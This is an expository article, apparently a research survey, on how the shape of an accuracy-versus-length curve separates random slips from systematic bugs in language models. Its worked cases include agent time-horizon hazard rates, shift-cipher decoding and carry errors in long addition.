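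A network that detects and repairs its errors produces a similar curve. If it slips with probability p per step while right, and recovers with probability r per step while wrong, accuracy levels off at r/(p + r). With p = 0.01 and r = 0.09, that is 90%. So a curve that stops falling is compatible with a noisy algorithm. When slips cancel only by accident, accuracy levels off at the rate of correct guessing, so a plateau well above that rate has some other cause, such as error repair.

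### A bug with the same curve

A bug can produce a straight line on the log plot without any noise, so the line does not show that the errors are slips. Suppose a bug's trigger appears in each column with probability q, independently of the other columns. The faulty procedure gets a problem right only if all n columns are free of the trigger, so its accuracy over random problems is (1 − q)^n. The randomness comes from the researcher's choice of problems, not from the network. The first error comes after i correct columns with probability q(1 − q)^i, the same distribution that slips would give.

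A student with the Smaller-From-Larger bug subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, which gives a wrong answer only when the smaller digit is on top. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the student gets a random column right 55% of the time. If the top number has the larger leading digit and all the lower columns are random, the student gets 55% of subtractions right with one lower column, 30% with two and 5% with five. Accuracy therefore decays exponentially with the number of lower columns, even though the procedure involves no chance.

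Accuracy falls more slowly when the trigger is rarer. A network might add correctly except that it always adds a 7 above an 8 to get 14. This trigger has a frequency of 0.01, so accuracy would be 90% at 10 columns and 37% at 100, the same as with a slip rate of 0.01. Collecting more random problems would not help to tell the two curves apart.

Comparing problems with and without the trigger separates the two explanations, as long as both kinds have the same number of steps. For example, 63 − 29 and 6,389 − 4,152 both take four operations, but only the first needs borrowing. A noisy algorithm is equally accurate on both types of problem, while Smaller-From-Larger always gets the first type wrong and the second right. Matching problems by the number of columns would be misleading, because borrowing adds operations, so a noisy algorithm would also do worse on problems that need it. The same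 comparison matters for the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues reported.

Language models showed something close to a local trigger on two puzzles in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026). In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The prompt explained the best strategy, and the model made each move in a separate call that contained only the current position, so earlier errors and growing text could not affect its moves.

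In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on nearly all moves, but with 12 or more pieces per side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting could not fix these errors. Pushkin and Abbé sampled answers for each move until one led by three votes, and o4-mini still solved only 16% of the puzzles with 12 pieces per side, down from 76% with 11. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. A model that keeps making the same error in the same position has something much like a bug, even if it doesn't make the error every time.

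The average slip rate can be low despite such moves. A Checkers Jumping puzzle with 13 pieces per side takes 195 moves. If three of them fail 60% of the time and the rest never fail, the average error rate is 0.9% per move. A constant 0.9% rate would give 16% accuracy, but accuracy is actually 0.4³, or 6%. For a given average rate, accuracy is always lower when the rate varies among the steps of a problem, though variation between problems raises it.

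### Problems of mixed difficulty

Suppose a network has a slip rate of 0.001 per step on half of the problems and 0.05 on the other half. Its accuracy is 79% at 10 steps and 46% at 100. If one constant slip rate applied to all the problems, accuracy would fall from 79% at 10 steps to 10% at 100. Someone who saw only the curve might conclude that the network becomes more reliable as it goes on.

The hazard is constant on every problem, but the average falls because attempts at the hard problems soon contain an error and drop out of the count. The average hazard is 2.6% at the first step. After 100 steps, more than 99% of the attempts without an error are on easy problems, and the average hazard is 0.13%. As long as the mixture of problems is the same at every length, mixing constant hazards can only flatten the curve.

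Averaging over networks also makes accuracy fall more slowly than a constant slip rate would predict. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step combined two earlier results by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the model had to return the last result. Over 55,000 problems, average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If a constant slip rate had produced the 63% at 5 steps, accuracy at 95 steps would have been about 0.02%.

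We can infer little about any single model from this slow decline. The 15 models ranged from 1.5 billion weights to about a trillion, and some were almost always wrong even at 5 steps, so they had little accuracy left to lose. The problems were also mixed, and accuracy was much lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction.

Some failures came from unreadable answers or missing steps rather than from errors within a step. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, and models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. A model that stops at step 60 of 95 is marked wrong even if every step up to that point was correct. The number of steps can also overstate how many affect the answer. In the procedures that could use any of the last seven results, some results never fed into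 the answer, so an error in one of those did not affect it.

### Accuracy cliffs

Hou and colleagues found curves that bend the other way. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three repetitive tasks to do without tools. The tasks were to replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two numbers of equal length, and multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are matrices from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short problems and then collapsed, which the researchers call an accuracy cliff. It fell below 50% at lengths ranging from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for additions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

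A constant slip rate fitted badly for all 19 combinations of model and task. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional position. If α is 1, the rate is constant. Three other two-parameter formulas fitted about as well, so the downward bend is well established but its exact form is not.

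Mixed difficulty cannot explain this bend because it has the opposite effect, and neither can a trigger that is equally likely in every column. Hou and colleagues infer that errors at one position affect the error rate at others, but their data are also consistent with independent slips that are equally likely at every position in a problem and more frequent in longer problems. Their curves show the share of fully correct answers at each length, not where each answer first went wrong.

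Suppose a problem has N steps and the chance of a slip at each step is N/10,000. Accuracy is then 99% at 10 steps, 37% at 100 and 2% at 200. The three figures are almost the same if the chance of a slip is instead 2t/10,000 at step t, whatever the total length. The position of the first error distinguishes the two cases. In failed problems with 100 steps, the first error falls in the first half 62% of the time if the chance is the same at every step, but only 35% of the time if it grows with each step.

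Another complication is that each prompt contained ten problems, so a prompt with 100-digit additions required about a thousand digits of answers. An error in one problem could have affected the next, and the results within a prompt were correlated.

Splitting the problems gave more direct evidence that length matters. If the slip rate per step were a constant p, splitting an N-step problem in half would not help, because two halves that each succeed with probability (1 − p)^(N/2) both succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, the same as the whole problem. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply Pauli strings in pieces and then combine the results. The length at which accuracy fell below 50% rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, partly because it made errors when combining the pieces.

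A sudden drop in accuracy as the number of steps grows is evidence against a noisy algorithm with a constant slip rate, but not against one whose steps become less reliable in longer texts. Soft attention could make steps less reliable, because attention is harder to concentrate on a few tokens in a longer text. A collection of heuristics that covers only short problems would also produce a sudden drop.

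### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make further errors more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the new total, without writing out its reasoning. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

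Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, but models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. Accuracy dropped as the share of errors increased, even for these large models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

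Self-conditioning does not change the hazard as defined here, because before the first error there are no errors for the model to imitate. If a model slips on 1% of steps until its first error and on 30% afterwards, its chance of getting all n steps right is still 0.99^n. Estimating the hazard therefore requires turns scored with an error-free history.

Accuracy averaged over all steps can be misleading because it includes steps taken after an earlier error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that a model with no errors so far becomes more likely to make one as the run goes on. But the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered from it, so later steps would be less accurate even if the hazard stayed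 constant.

At the same overall error rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free than independent errors do. If 5% of steps are wrong and the errors are independent, only 0.6% of 100-step runs are error-free. If the errors instead fill blocks of ten consecutive steps, nearly 60% are. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models, attributes a faster-than-exponential drop in success to models persisting in their errors. That explanation works only if the models would otherwise have recovered from isolated errors. The average success rate was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. Pooling ten models of different ability could account for some of the levelling off.

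*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about reasoning models. On most of its tasks, each part of a long answer was less likely to be right when more of the earlier parts were wrong, including for reasoning models. But the models made these earlier errors themselves, and a model that has already made many errors is probably working on a hard problem, where it would make more errors anyway. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors deliberately.

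Planted errors can also affect what the next errors look like. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the prompts of 11 models, and performance on reasoning tasks dropped by 10–20%. The new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. A single slip early in a text could therefore lead to a series of similar errors that look like a bug. Counting only the steps up to and including the first error in each run is a safer way to estimate a slip rate.

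### What each curve shape supports

No curve identifies a single explanation, but each one rules some out and suggests what to measure next.

| Log accuracy as the number of steps grows | Explanations that fit | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in a straight line | Independent slips at a constant rate, or a bug whose trigger is equally likely at every step | Problems with the same number of steps but no trigger |
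| Levels off at the rate of correct guessing | Slips that can cancel, or a procedure that breaks down and leaves the network guessing | Whether the logarithm of accuracy minus the guessing rate falls in a straight line |
| Flattens but stays above the guessing rate | Mixed difficulty, repaired errors, or a hazard that falls along the problem | Repeated runs of each problem |
| Bends downwards | Steps that are less reliable in longer problems, a hazard that rises along the problem, or heuristics that cover only short problems | The position of the first error, and splitting the problem into pieces |
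| Stays level below 100% | A bug whose trigger is equally common at all lengths, such as a second number larger than the first in subtraction | Accuracy with and without the trigger |

### The half-life of AI agents

The same reasoning is central to a debate about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and reading the results. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

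Toby Ord proposed in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Under this model, an agent's time horizon for 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its horizon for 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the task.

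People did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, or that the curve might combine people of different ability, each with a constant hazard.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

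success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he gives typical values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

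The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's time horizon. With a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 93% of six-minute tasks and 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, it succeeds on 84% and 6%. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a horizon for 99% success that is one-twentieth as long. Ord concludes that such high-reliability horizons are deeply uncertain.

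Ord had raised the possibility of a mixture for people, and it applies equally to tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty can always produce a Weibull curve with k below 1. Such a mixture can also produce METR's curve, unless the curve is unusually steep. In one simulation of such tasks, the fitted k was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates therefore do not show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

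Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, two independent runs are as likely to both succeed as a single run is to succeed on a task twice as long. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties does not change with length. In the earlier example with slip rates of 0.001 and 0.05, a single run succeeds on 46% of 100-step problems. Two runs both succeed on 41%, which is also the accuracy of a single run at 200 steps. If the hazard falls within each task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

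Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The five most capable models in the earlier release showed evidence of a rising one. Most of the leading models in the later release also seemed to have a rising hazard, but not when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent, and runs that tend to fail together for some outside reason would make the hazard appear to rise.

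### Why human minutes are a poor count of steps

All these curves use human time in place of n, the number of steps in the formula (1 − p)^n. If the number of steps were proportional to human time, a 30-minute task would give an agent ten times as many chances to fail as a 3-minute task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 models and compared this with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with human time below and above that range. It therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

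The times are also uncertain. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate. A person may also spend an hour on sixty routine operations or on one difficult idea, and these give an agent very different numbers of chances to slip.

Counting tokens has a similar weakness. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only 5–10% of the tokens in a long text are critical, meaning that they depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. If the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, accuracy falls more slowly than exponentially with length, even if the slip rate per critical token is constant.

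METR's data cannot show whether the hazard rises within a task or whether difficulty grows faster than human time, because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao suggests that researchers could find out by running agents repeatedly on progressively longer opening portions of the same task. Even a constant hazard would not show what caused the failures, since a bug whose trigger appears at random points in a task would give an agent the same half-life as random slips.

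## Input features that predict failure apart from step count

Comparing problems with equal numbers of steps separates a bug such as Smaller-From-Larger from random slips, and the same test works for any feature of the input, not only a suspected trigger. If every step has the same slip rate and slips are independent, accuracy depends only on the number of steps n. For any other feature x of the input,

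P(right | n, x) = P(right | n)

If a network fails more often on problems with some feature than on others with the same number of steps, this simple kind of noisy algorithm can't fully explain its errors.

Two test sets in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) allow such a comparison. Both contain sums of three-digit numbers, such as 231 + 124 in one and 256 + 142 in the other. Neither sum has a carry, so the column method takes three additions for each, and someone working from right to left would find them equally easy. But the middle digits of the second sum add up to 9, so any carry from the units would spread to the hundreds. A network that writes the hundreds digit first and looks only one column ahead would have to guess that digit in the second sum.

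### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is *relevant* if a correct procedure must account for it, as column addition must account for carries. Some relevant features are less obvious, such as the final digits of a number written in binary. A feature is *irrelevant* if no step of the procedure uses it. In addition, for example, how often the answer appears in print is irrelevant.

A relevant feature that predicts failure may trigger a bug, or it may mark a step with a higher slip rate than the others. It may also be a sign that the researcher has miscounted the steps. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small language models 16,991 multiplications and found that at nearly every problem size, accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. But carries add steps, which could explain some of the drop.

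Miscounted steps are a less likely explanation when the feature that predicts failure is irrelevant to the task. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list, and checked whether it first picked out the right number. It picked the right one more often when the number's final digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9, although copying a number takes the same steps whatever its digits are. Small digits are more common in the text that models learn from. Mistral-7B wrote too many of them even on a set of arithmetic problems where all ten digits were equally frequent in the correct answers. The excess was largest at the first wrong digit of an answer.

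Features irrelevant to a task don't always affect accuracy. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), a word's frequency has little effect on whether models count its letters correctly. Errors increase with the length of the word, and even more with the number of letters that occur more than once. Longer words also tend to have more repeated letters, so these correlations do not show how much each contributes.

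The same comparison works within a long problem if the number of moves already made is held fixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a model solving Tower of Hanoi failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with 10. If this held on average, it would be good evidence that puzzle size matters. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because with a constant slip rate of 1% per move, 39% of runs would fail within 50 moves and 37% would get through 100.

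### The shift-cipher experiment

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding means moving each letter back three places. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses this task because it lets a researcher vary the number of steps, the familiarity of the task and the probability of the answer separately.

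Counting back through the alphabet takes k steps per letter for a shift of k, so a seven-letter word takes 7k steps. Counting forward 26 − k places leads to the same letter, so someone who always goes the shorter way needs only 7 × min(k, 26 − k) steps. A shift of 25 then takes as few steps as a shift of 1, and a shift of 13 takes the most.

A shift of 13 is by far the most common in web text because internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear in tutorials.

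Prabhakar and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by scoring letter strings with GPT-2, an older language model, and sorting them into five bins. The most probable bin contains words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contains nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Every string has seven letters and two tokens, so the bins do not differ in length. They combined 100 strings per bin with all 25 shifts to make 12,500 problems.

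The researchers used four prompts. The standard one explained the cipher and gave an example. The second had the model write out the decoded letters one at a time before giving the word, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The third supplied a number for each letter and had the model convert each letter to its number, subtract the shift and convert the result back. The fourth posed the same problem entirely in numbers. Most of the analysis concerns the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with greedy decoding, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

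### Five predicted curves

Each hypothesis about how the model decodes predicts a different pattern. The percentages below for noisy steps are based on an assumed slip rate of 1% per place moved.

| Way of decoding | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 | Probable and improbable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | No difference |
| Noisy steps, always backwards | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% | No difference |
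| Noisy steps, shorter direction | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% | No difference |
| Memorized shifts | Raised | Low | Highest | Low | No difference |
| Preference for probable answers | Same | Same | Same | Same | Large difference |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts. Writing out the letters raised its average accuracy to 32%, and its accuracy across shifts then showed several of these patterns. Accuracy generally fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and rose from 20 to 25, as it would if GPT-4 shifted letters in the shorter direction and sometimes made random errors at each step. It jumped at 13, where noise alone would make it lowest. GPT-4 was also much more accurate on probable answers than on improbable ones that took the same number of steps. At shift 13, it decoded 70% of the strings in the most probable bin and 26% in the least probable.

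GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the version in numbers, so its errors with letters do not come from an inability to subtract. The two versions are equivalent as puzzles, but solving them may take different steps. Subtracting 13 is a single operation, as is subtracting 3, but counting back through the alphabet takes more steps for a larger shift. The prompt that converted letters to numbers and back gave better results than the one that wrote out only the letters, but accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13, which subtraction does not explain.

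### Separating the predictors with a regression

Prabhakar and colleagues tested these impressions with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several features changes the odds of a right answer while the others stay fixed. For a shift of k, their model was

log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × (log probability of the encoded string) + β₂ × (log probability of the answer) + β₃ × (frequency of the shift) + β₄ × k + β₅ × min(k, 26 − k)

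The frequencies came from C4, a public collection of web text. Every predictor except the probability of the encoded string was statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. GPT-4's accuracy therefore depended on the number of steps, but a noisy algorithm with one slip rate cannot explain the effects of the answer's probability and the shift's familiarity.

The p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. With 12,500 answers, even a small effect can be highly significant, and the answers are not fully independent because the same 500 strings recur at every shift. The regression also assumes that the log odds of a correct answer change linearly with step count, whereas independent slips make the logarithm of accuracy fall linearly. The two are close when accuracy is low but differ when it is high, and the other predictors can absorb some of the mismatch.

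Correlation between the predictors is a more serious problem for the claim about memorization. Shifts 1 and 3 are both common and easy, so success on them could come from either property. Only shift 13 is common and hard, so the evidence for memorization rests largely on that one shift. The two measures of step count, k and min(k, 26 − k), do not have this problem. They are uncorrelated over shifts 1 to 25 because the second is symmetrical around 13.

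How often a shift appears on the web is also only a rough guide to how familiar a particular model is with it. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random letters and asked which shift had produced them, a question with no right answer. Each model favoured different shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one low shift, perhaps the shift of 3 used in the classic Caesar cipher, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its choices more widely and gave more weight to high shifts.

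### Right letters and wrong words

The written letters make it possible to see where the answer's probability has its effect. In the following counts, each row covers 100 strings.

| Shift and answer | All letters right | Final answer right | Wrong letters, right answer | Right letters, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
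| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

GPT-4 decoded the individual letters of nonsense strings about as accurately as those of real words. The difference in its final answers arose almost entirely when it combined the letters. For example, after writing S, T, A, Z, it might answer STAY, which corrects the error if the Z was a slip but introduces one if the Z was correct.

A network's accuracy can therefore depend on an irrelevant feature even if the network carries out a procedure in the same way on every problem. Suppose the letters favour STAZ over STAY by 20 to 1, but STAY is 100 times as probable to begin with. A system that multiplies these odds will favour STAY by 5 to 1. The answer's probability determines which errors the system repairs and which correct results it loses, but doesn't affect how often a letter goes wrong.

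The counts also support memorization at shift 13. GPT-4 gave the right improbable answer after writing wrong letters 19 times at shift 13, compared with once at shift 4. A preference for real words cannot explain how wrong letters led to answers like "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 the model has also memorized how to map the encoded string directly to the answer. The written letters still mattered in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt.

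### Noise with a pattern

Some of GPT-4's errors came from random sampling. At shift 13, its accuracy was 30% with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and 0.33% at temperature 1. That drop would occur if, even on the strings that greedy decoding got right, the correct letter had a probability of only about one half at each of the seven positions. But greedy decoding still got 70% of the strings wrong, and sampling cannot explain those errors, which arise in the calculations that produce the probabilities.

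Part of that remaining noise had a pattern. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues measured how far GPT-4 moved each letter. The distances peaked at the intended shift and again at 26 minus that shift. For instance, a shift of 22 encodes G as C. Moving C back 22 places or forward 4 recovers G, but GPT-4 unusually often moved back 4 places, which gives Y. It seems to have combined the distance of the forward strategy with the direction of the backward one.

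A preference for familiar shifts could explain the second peak for a shift of 23, because 26 − 23 is 3, a familiar shift. It would not explain the peaks at 4, 5 and 6, which are not common shifts. Slips in counting would not explain them either, since a miscount should usually land close to the right letter.

Choosing the wrong direction is a single error, and its probability need not grow with the number of places moved. It is still included in the regression's estimate of the shift's effect, because the outcome variable is only whether the final answer was right. It would help to know whether GPT-4 chose a direction once for each word or separately for each letter. If all seven letters of a word had moved the wrong way, the error would look more like a switch to a faulty procedure than like seven slips.

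Confusing the two directions is another possible reason for the jump in accuracy at 13, but can explain little of it. The error does no harm at 13, the only shift for which both directions lead to the same letter. In the counts above, however, GPT-4 got all the letters right less often at shift 13 than at shift 4, and the high accuracy at 13 came from the final answers.

In multiplication, Bolton and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match in four cases out of nine, or 44%. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such pattern, though they also got far fewer problems right. Qwen3.5-2B apparently tracked the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

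### Features left out of the model

The regression by Prabhakar and colleagues did not control for whether a letter has to wrap around the end of the alphabet, as when going back three places from B leads to Y. Suppose a decoder always goes backwards, makes no slips, and gets exactly these letters wrong. If letters are evenly spread, a shift of k makes k/26 of them wrap around, so the decoder gets a seven-letter string right with probability (1 − k/26)⁷. Its accuracy would be 76% at shift 1, 42% at shift 3 and 1% at shift 12. If the decoder took the shorter direction instead, accuracy would rise again towards shift 25.

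This bug would produce much the same curve as two-way noise, and in the regression it would look like an effect of the number of steps. Sorting the strings at a single shift by how many letters pass the end of the alphabet would reveal it. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives some reason to suspect such a problem. When models wrote their own instructions for the cipher, the gains were largest at uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to continue past the end. GPT-4o also often misplaced S and T at a shift of 10, so some letters may be harder than others.

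### What counts as a step

The test holds the number of steps fixed only for the procedure the researcher has in mind. GPT-4's letter counts fit badly with a procedure that takes one step per place moved. At shift 4, seven letters take 28 steps, and 26% of the strings in the probable bin had all their letters right. At the same slip rate, about 1% would be right after the 91 steps of shift 13, but 16% were. Familiarity with shift 13 may have helped with the letters as well. Or much of the difficulty may have been the same for every letter, however far it had to move, as it would be if the network recalled pairs of letters instead of counting.

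Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to write a table pairing each letter with its replacement before encoding or decoding a text, which should have removed the need to count. The tables were 100% accurate. With a correct table, each letter takes one lookup whatever the shift, yet accuracy on real words was 80% at shift 3, 10% at shift 6 and 2% at shift 9. The model must have been doing something other than looking up each letter.

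### Newer models

Musawi and Lu also compared real words with nonsense at the same shift, using 25 texts of each kind. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it decoded 100% of the real texts at shift 3, 80% at shift 6 and 68% at shift 9. It decoded 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. So the larger shifts reduced accuracy only on real words, although 25 texts are too few to rule out a modest decline on nonsense. Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of real words to memorized pairs of words and their encoded forms. If GPT-4o repairs wrong letters, as GPT-4 was seen to do, that would produce the same advantage.

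*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The paper also compared a shift of 13 with a shift of 12, which is rare on the web but takes one fewer step per letter. o1 did about equally well at both on the most probable answers, but it did better at 13 on less probable ones, where familiarity outweighed the extra step per letter.

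Accuracy cannot show a difference in difficulty when it is near 100% on both sides of a comparison, so McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens in o1's hidden reasoning. o1 used far more tokens at shift 12 than at shift 13, even on a test where its accuracy was nearly the same for both. It also used more for improbable answers than for probable ones. Two problems that take the same number of steps by the textbook method can therefore take the model different amounts of work, which makes it harder to say that a comparison has held the number of steps fixed.

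Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini on 25 strings at each of the 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, it decoded 98.4% of them correctly. The ten errors are too few to show which input features predict failure. All the strings came from the most probable bin, where a preference for real words helps, so the result does not show whether o3-mini would do as well on strings like "xcbrouw".

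## Carry errors in long addition and their two explanations

Addition leaves less doubt about what counts as a step, because any correct procedure has to account for every column total and every carry. Researchers have explained one common kind of error, the missed carry, in two ways. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so 1 carries into the tens. The tens then add up to 10 with the carry, so 1 carries into the hundreds and the answer is 402. Someone working from the right knows both carries before writing the hundreds digit, but a language model usually writes that digit first, so it needs the carries before it has written the other digits. If it misses the carry into the hundreds, its answer starts with 3.

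A carry error could be a random slip by a model that handles carries correctly but sometimes misjudges a borderline column. It could also come from a faulty procedure that doesn't include enough columns to the right to find the carry, in which case a column whose digits add up to 9 would trigger the error.

### Errors in borderline columns

Bie and colleagues gave seven language models 100 additions of two random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code usually calculated the sum in a short script and did much better than the others. The accuracy of the other models fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

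A *close carry* is a column whose correct total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where a carry is needed. To classify a wrong answer, Bie and colleagues found the first wrong digit from the left and looked at the column to its right. They counted a close carry error if the digit was one too high and that column's total was 9, or if the digit was one too low and the total was 10. For example, answering 302 to 147 + 255 is a close carry error because the hundreds digit is one too low and the tens column totals 10. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 contains no close carry, because the 9 in the answer comes from a total of 19.

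The two combinations in the definition were much more common than any other pairing of error and column total. If off-by-one errors were unrelated to the next column, only about one in ten would count as a close carry error, because with random digits each of the two totals occurs in slightly under 10% of columns.

The other common error, misalignment, is more systematic. The model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The shift was usually one digit in the Gemini and Gemma models, but three digits, the length of a full number token, in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1.

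Together, the two types accounted for between 55.6% (Gemma 3 27B) and 92.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of a model's errors. The share was 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% for GPT-5. Most of Claude's errors were close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

### A coin toss at every close carry

To explain the close carry errors, Bie and colleagues propose that a model makes an error at each close carry independently with probability p and gets all other columns right. The earlier formulas for independent slips then apply, with close carries as the steps.

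They tested this on problems, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries, and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they chose the p that reproduced its total error rate on these problems, then compared the predicted and actual positions of the first error.

Because p comes from the total error rate, the coin model always matches that rate, and the test checks only the shape of the distribution. If a network gets a fifth of the problems right, p is about 0.10. The first error should then fall on the first close carry in 10% of problems and on the fifteenth in 2.3%. For a more accurate network with p = 0.01, the figures are 1% and 0.87%. The predicted curve is then nearly flat, so a good fit shows little more than that the errors are spread evenly over the close carries.

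The predicted and actual distributions were often close, and the fit was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues note that this matches a general rise in accuracy for the lowest digits.

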